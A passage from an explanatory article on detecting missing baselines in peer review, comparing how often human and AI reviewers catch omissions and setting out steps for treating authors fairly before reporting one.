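None of these studies measures what share of missing baselines human reviewers catch. Reviewers do catch some, since Liu and Zhai found 353 ICLR submissions for which a reviewer had named an earlier paper that the submission didn't cite.

Changes made during peer review support the same conclusion. *Peer reviewers equally critique theory, method, and writing* (2021) compared 40 manuscripts before and after review. Of the 1,929 references in the two sets of versions, 335 (17%) were added during review. About two-thirds of all changes to references could be due to reviewers' comments. Many of the added references were probably background reading, and authors can cite a prior method without adding it to their results table.

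One reviewer is unlikely to check everything. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026) sorted the comments on 3,900 NeurIPS and ICLR papers into 23 subcategories and found that a single reviewer covers about five. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), Kim, Yoon and colleagues studied reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. On average, one human reviewer raised 25.8% of the points that another raised.

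That figure allows a rough estimate. If each reviewer independently had a 25.8% chance of noticing a given problem, the chance that at least one of three would notice it is

1 − (1 − 0.258)³ ≈ 0.59

or 59%. The assumption is generous for missing baselines. Reviewers agree most on obvious problems, and three people who read the same part of the literature may all be unaware of the same paper. An estimate based on natural science journals may also not carry over to machine learning.

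AI reviewers may be especially likely to miss omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, which Litvak had created by deleting information. Seven cases are few, and a deleted detail differs from a baseline that was never there, but a reviewer can notice either one only by knowing what the paper should contain.

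Pairing an AI reviewer with a person is probably better than adding a second AI reviewer. Kim and colleagues found that human reviewers did not raise about a quarter of the AI reviewers' points, and that AI reviewers overlapped with one another far more than people did (21% compared with 3%). For missing baselines, the person should write down the expected competitors before reading the AI's list, to keep the two searches independent.

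### Treating the authors fairly

Both human and AI reviewers raise false objections. *LLMs Assist NLP Researchers* (2024) found that a major reason for deficient human reviews was that reviewers misunderstood the paper or overlooked information in it. *Sem-Detect* (2026) used software to count false statements and found an average of 0.32 per human review and between 0.03 and 0.17 per AI review. AI reviews may contain fewer partly because their comments are safer and more superficial. ICLR's 2026 guidelines call false claims in a review a violation of its code of ethics.

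The reviewer should first look up when the supposed baseline became public, using the original record rather than a date supplied by a model, and then apply the conference's rule on concurrent work. According to an AI-written summary of the ScholarPeer comparisons, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer often cited papers from after the submission date, which the submission could not have used as baselines.

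The reviewer should also check that the method is missing from the paper and that it applies to the paper's problem. It may be in the appendix or under another name, and Kim and colleagues report that AI reviewers often make mistakes because they lose track of long papers and supplementary files. *Can LLMs Identify Critical Limitations within Scientific Research?* (2025) includes a prompt with the warning that a related paper may have a different goal, in which case its baselines don't apply.

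Next, the report should show the overlap by putting the paper's claim beside the passage or score that conflicts with it. For GapWeaver, the reviewer might write:

> The introduction describes GapWeaver as the first method to fill sensor gaps using wind direction. A 2021 paper on smoke mapping already weights weather stations by wind direction (Section 3). Please cite it and explain what GapWeaver adds. If we have misread the smoke-mapping method, please tell us where.

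This names the disputed claim and the omitted paper without accusing anyone of hiding it. An omission is rarely evidence of intent, since the search may have missed the paper.

The authors should then have a chance to reply before the reviewer lowers a score or publishes the finding. They may know that the benchmark changed between versions, that the other method needs data they don't have, or that the baseline is in the supplement. For example, ScholarPeer's review of a paper on protecting private labels listed a method called CoAE as a missing baseline. One of ScholarPeer's agents had already suggested that the authors might have left it out because they were comparing only methods that disguise the training signals, and CoAE works differently. That may not be a sufficient reason, but the authors are the right people to defend it.

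A reply matters more when someone audits many papers at once. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) withdrew its earlier finding that 17% of the citations in a set of AI surveys could not be traced. The apparent fabrications came from the audit's software, which had joined identifiers to the text after them and mistaken pieces of tables for references. The revised version recommends checking a sample of positive findings by hand before reporting a rate. An audit that names individual papers should check every positive finding by hand.
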